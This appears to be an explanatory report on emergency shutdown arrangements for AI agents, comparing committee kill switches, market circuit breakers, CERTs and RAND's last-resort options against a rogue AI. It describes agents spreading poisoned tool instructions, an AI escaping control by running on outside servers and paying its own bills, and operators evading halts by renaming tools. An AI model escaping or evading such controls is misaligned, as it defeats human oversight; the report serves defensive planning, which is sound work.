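Letting each relying party decide for itself avoids most legal trouble and leaves no central decision-maker for an attacker to capture. But Pomelo can keep operating if even a few careless sites still accept it. A committee can reduce this problem without giving orders by publishing signed warnings that members' software follows automatically unless the member opts out. Most members would probably keep the default, so coverage would be nearly as good as under a binding order, and any member could still overrule a bad warning.

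### How many signatures to require

A high threshold makes abuse difficult but may leave the committee unable to act. If each of 12 members can be reached within an hour with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least *k* of them can sign is

`Σ C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i = k to 12`

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from 12. The same formula gives the chance of abuse if *p* is instead the probability that a member would sign an improper order, whether because of a stolen key, a bribe or a threat.

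| Signatures needed | Available within an hour (*p* = 0.8) | Available at night (*p* = 0.5) | Chance of abuse (*p* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 11% |
| 7 | 98% | 39% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 9 | 79% | 7% | 1 in 6 million |

Nine signatures, the number Arbitrum's council requires, are available about 79 percent of the time, and seven are available about 98 percent of the time. If failing to reach the threshold allows another hour of theft, the nine-signature rule costs an average of about $8,200 per emergency, and the seven-signature rule costs about $780. But lowering the threshold from nine to seven makes abuse about 300 times as likely.

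The estimated probabilities of abuse are too low because members aren't independent. Suppose five of the 12 work for one company, and an attacker gets control of it. The attacker then needs four of the other seven members to reach nine signatures, which has a probability of about 0.3 percent. Reaching seven signatures takes only two of them, which has a probability of 15 percent.

In March 2022, thieves stole about $620 million from Ronin, a blockchain network built for an online game. Moving money out required signatures from five of nine validators, and one company, Sky Mavis, ran four of them. Another organisation had once let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf, and nobody had withdrawn the permission when the arrangement ended. The thieves therefore got all five signatures by breaking into Sky Mavis. A shutdown committee should limit how many members share an employer, a country or a supplier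 of key-storage software, and check for outdated signing permissions.

Different actions can require different numbers of signatures. Three signatures are available on 98 percent of nights, so three members could order the two-hour block. The 11 percent chance of abuse would be tolerable because an abusive block would cost $12,000 and end by itself, but it would be intolerable for a permanent ban. Extending the block would take nine signatures, and more members would be awake by then. The rules should also forbid the same three people from ordering another block as soon as the first one ends.

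### Stock-market circuit breakers

American stock exchanges have had common rules for halting trading together since 1988, but first needed them in 1997. Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020) separates automatic halts, called circuit breakers, from the powers that officials can choose to use. Reid and colleagues suggest circuit breakers as the main model for agents. With circuit breakers, nobody has to settle who decides during an emergency, because the exchanges have agreed on the rule in advance.

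All U.S. stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies' share prices, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. They stop for another 15 minutes if it falls 13 percent, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 percent. Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, and neither can begin after 3:25 p.m.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), an order that made the current rules permanent, recounts the several attempts it took to find these numbers. The original triggers were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index. As share prices rose, a fall of a given number of points became less serious, and the first halt, in October 1997, came after a fall of only 4.5 percent. When trading resumed, prices fell to the next trigger. Regulators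 then switched to percentages and set the lowest trigger at 10 percent. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the market dropped 9 percent and recovered without setting off the breaker, so regulators lowered that trigger to 7 percent.

The circuit breakers worked mechanically in March 2020, when the pandemic triggered them on four days. Each day, the exchanges and regulators opened a conference call before the market had fallen 7 percent and kept it open until trading resumed. More than 9,000 stocks and funds all stopped trading on time. About 5,000 options trades went through after the halts began, and the exchanges cancelled them. On 16 March, the market fell 7 percent within one second of opening, before most of the stocks in the index had begun trading.

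It is less clear whether the halts calmed traders. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms, concludes that the halts appear to have reduced volatility without causing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' industry group, also reported favourably in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. The SEC agreed that the halts did no apparent harm but found the evidence on volatility inconclusive. On three of the four days, the market closed lower than it was when the halt began. Nobody can know how it would have closed without a halt, and there were only four cases.

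The analogy with agents is good in one respect. Like falling prices, poisoned instructions can spread from one program to another faster than people can follow, and a pause gives people time to find out what is happening. It is weaker in several others:

- Everyone can see the S&P 500. No comparable number shows how badly a population of agents is misbehaving, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds for agents are hard to set.
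- American exchanges need the SEC's approval for their rules. Nobody approves the rules of an open environment, so an agent can move to a platform that has no circuit breaker.
- A share that nobody trades for 15 minutes is still the same share. An agent that stops halfway through a booking may have charged the customer without reserving the room.
- Exchanges could cancel the late options trades. Nobody can cancel a payment in ether.

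Reid and colleagues also want the triggers for agents to be secret, so that agents can't stay just below them. Market triggers are public, which lets traders prepare and outsiders check that an exchange followed its own rules. A platform could get most of both benefits by publishing what it will do and for how long, but giving the exact threshold only to an auditor.

The idea fits best inside a single marketplace. Reid and colleagues suggest that the marketplace first slow agents down and pause everything only if that fails. They also suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. A ten-minute delay on payments to new wallets would give the operators of the 3,000 agents a chance to stop many of the stolen deposits without halting any agents.

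### Computer emergency response teams

The other model, the computer emergency response team (CERT), dates from the same autumn as the first circuit-breaker rules. In November 1988 the Morris worm disrupted thousands of the computers then on the internet. Administrators had trouble warning one another, partly because many had disconnected from the network they normally used to communicate. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency funded a CERT at Carnegie Mellon University. Hundreds of organisations now run similar teams, which collect reports, check them, warn the people affected and keep lists of people to call at night.

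Most teams can only advise, and those that can give orders usually have authority over only a small group. In December 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network-management program. The US government's cybersecurity agency ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions and report back by noon the next day. As many as 18,000 customers had installed the updates, but the agency could not give orders to most of them.

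The Orion case closely resembles the hotel-price tool case, because in both an attacker uses a trusted update to reach many organisations at once. A response team for agents could confirm the hidden instructions, publish the tool's exact version and the address of Pomelo's wallet, and phone the largest platforms. It would need little legal authority, because each operator would still decide what to do. The Conficker Working Group got registries in more than 100 countries to cooperate in much the same way.

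But a response team needs to know whom to call. A CERT can usually find an organisation through its network addresses, but someone who runs an agent on a rented server under a self-created identity may not have given anyone their contact details. Response teams also rely on people wanting to fix the problem. They would work well with the 200 honest operators, who are losing money, but not at all with Pomelo's operator.

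A response team can establish the facts and share them across platforms while circuit breakers slow the damage within each one. Neither would stop an agent whose operator has not joined any such scheme.

### The case against any emergency switch

Critics of emergency switches argue that the switch may be more dangerous than the agents. A company that helps run it has an incentive to use it against competitors. A government can pressure the people who hold the keys, perhaps with an order that forbids them to talk about it. An attacker who gains control of the switch, or who fakes convincing evidence, can stop thousands of honest businesses at once.

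An honest mistake can do just as much damage. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, the company that now sells the AI Kill Switch, sent out a faulty security software update. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that it grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand, and Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights days later. A system designed to stop agents everywhere would be at least as dangerous if used carelessly, and hospitals may depend on some of those agents.

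Supporters offer four safeguards, which vary in how much they help.

Narrow scope is the most valuable safeguard because it limits the damage from every kind of misuse. A committee that can block only named tools and identities can't accidentally shut down a hospital's scheduling agent unless someone names it. Operators could also register critical services for an exemption, so that a halt slows those services or alerts their staff instead of stopping them. The drawback of a narrow scope is that Pomelo's operator can rename the tool, and the committee then has to act again.

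Automatic expiry means a halt ends unless someone justifies renewing it. This protects people who have no lawyer, because they can wait for the halt to end instead of challenging it. The protection fails if the committee renews every halt as a formality, so renewal should require some new evidence and more signatures than the original order.

Public logs let outsiders spot favouritism, such as a committee repeatedly halting one member's competitors. Publishing an order before it takes effect would warn the target, so the committee could publish a hash of the order at once and the text a day later. Anyone could then check the text against the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. Logs also help members resist secret pressure, because they can't comply without it showing in the log.

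Appeals help least in a short emergency. A reviewer who takes a day to decide can only compensate a business for a two-hour block, because the block has already ended. Appeals matter much more for extensions and permanent bans, where the reviewer can still lift the order in time.

With these limits, a switch that blocks named tools for two hours seems worth having. But the critics have the better argument on a general power to halt all agents, because none of the safeguards would keep the harm from a mistaken halt small.

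### RAND's three last resorts

All these arrangements assume that somebody cooperative controls the machines. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes how an AI system might escape that control by arranging to run on computers outside its developer's reach and either paying its own bills or hiding from whoever was paying. "They can't unplug you," Aguirre told the Associated Press in an article carried by ABC News. Others interviewed for the article found this far-fetched. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne, attributed the Hugging Face break-in to negligence, not to an exceptionally capable AI going rogue.

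*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three extreme measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone if such a system spread worldwide and threatened catastrophe.

The most destructive is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that induces sudden voltages in wires and circuits. At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and possibly destroy the parts connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and data centres may have similar protection. One explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres,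 would take

`15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions`

with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The pulses might wreck power grids more reliably than computers, so people could lose the equipment they needed to fight back while the AI restored itself from backups. Other nuclear powers might also take the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but probably incomplete. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

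- The companies that run the internet's main long-distance networks could all withdraw the announcements that tell other networks where to send data. Many of these companies are outside the United States, and automatic systems might undo the change.
- The 12 organisations that run the domain name system's root servers could switch them off. Nine have their headquarters in the United States. Saved copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses, which need no lookup.
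- People could physically disconnect the places where networks meet. There are more than 1,500 of these, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Cutting off the 10 to 20 largest meeting points and some important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Any of these measures would interrupt banking, emergency services and much else, and would only slow the AI's spread. People would still have to find and remove the existing copies, and coordinate that work without the internet.

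The remaining option is to release another AI. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue system needed. Another would find and delete copies of the rogue system. A government could give this second program an advantage by running it on whole data centres, while the rogue system might have only the computing power it could steal. But a program able to beat such an opponent might need so much independence that its makers couldn't control it either. If they built an off switch into the vermin, the rogue AI might find and use it. Vermeer rates these tools as more likely to work than the other two options, but also as highly speculative.

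Vermeer's assessment deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and anything that needs long negotiation with other countries. The poor prospects for acting alone are therefore not evidence that coordinated action would fail. Vermeer concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis, so that many local responses can happen quickly, and should put most of their effort into prevention.

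In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise they ran four times. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on security, and had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted a detailed response plan to be ready before such a crisis began. Although an exercise can't show how real officials would behave, it can identify gaps in their preparation.

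### What to measure in a drill

Stock exchanges rehearse trading halts. According to the MWCB Working Group, the systems that distribute market data run four tests a year, and every exchange must join at least two. The group also recommended that important trading firms confirm each year that they can, or have at least tried to, receive a halt message, process the restart and send orders afterwards. Preparations for a 2019 test revealed that the main exchanges had different plans for reopening the morning after a full-day halt. They agreed on a common procedure and tested it in September 2020, before they had needed to use it.

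Agent operators could run similar drills with a harmless test agent. The organisers would give it an identity, credentials and a few dollars, let it trade for a month, and then declare it dangerous without warning the members in advance. Another team would play its operator and try to keep it trading.

| Measure | How to test it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to refusal | Offer each site a small transaction every minute after the order | An average hides the slowest sites, which are where a real agent would go |
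| Share of relying parties reached | Count the sites that refuse within the target time | Sites outside the scheme don't appear in the count |
| Time until the agent returns | Let the other team re-enter under a new name | A team with a deadline may give up sooner than a criminal |
| Time to undo a wrongful halt | Declare the order a mistake and see when every site accepts the agent again | The official list may be correct while old copies remain in use |

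A shutdown's reach should be weighted by each site's size. If 90 of 100 sites refuse the agent within 75 minutes, but the other ten handle 40 percent of all bookings, the agent still has access to 40 percent of the market.

Drills need repeating before anyone relies on their results. If each drill has the same chance of failing, 20 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Some drills should take place at night and on holidays, when the committee is most likely to miss its quorum.

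Members will be tempted to skip the last measure, because restoring an agent is less exciting than stopping one. The organisers could make every other drill a false alarm and keep timing until every site has readmitted the agent. If members need a week to readmit an agent, a block meant to last two hours will last a week, so the committee should demand much stronger evidence before ordering one.
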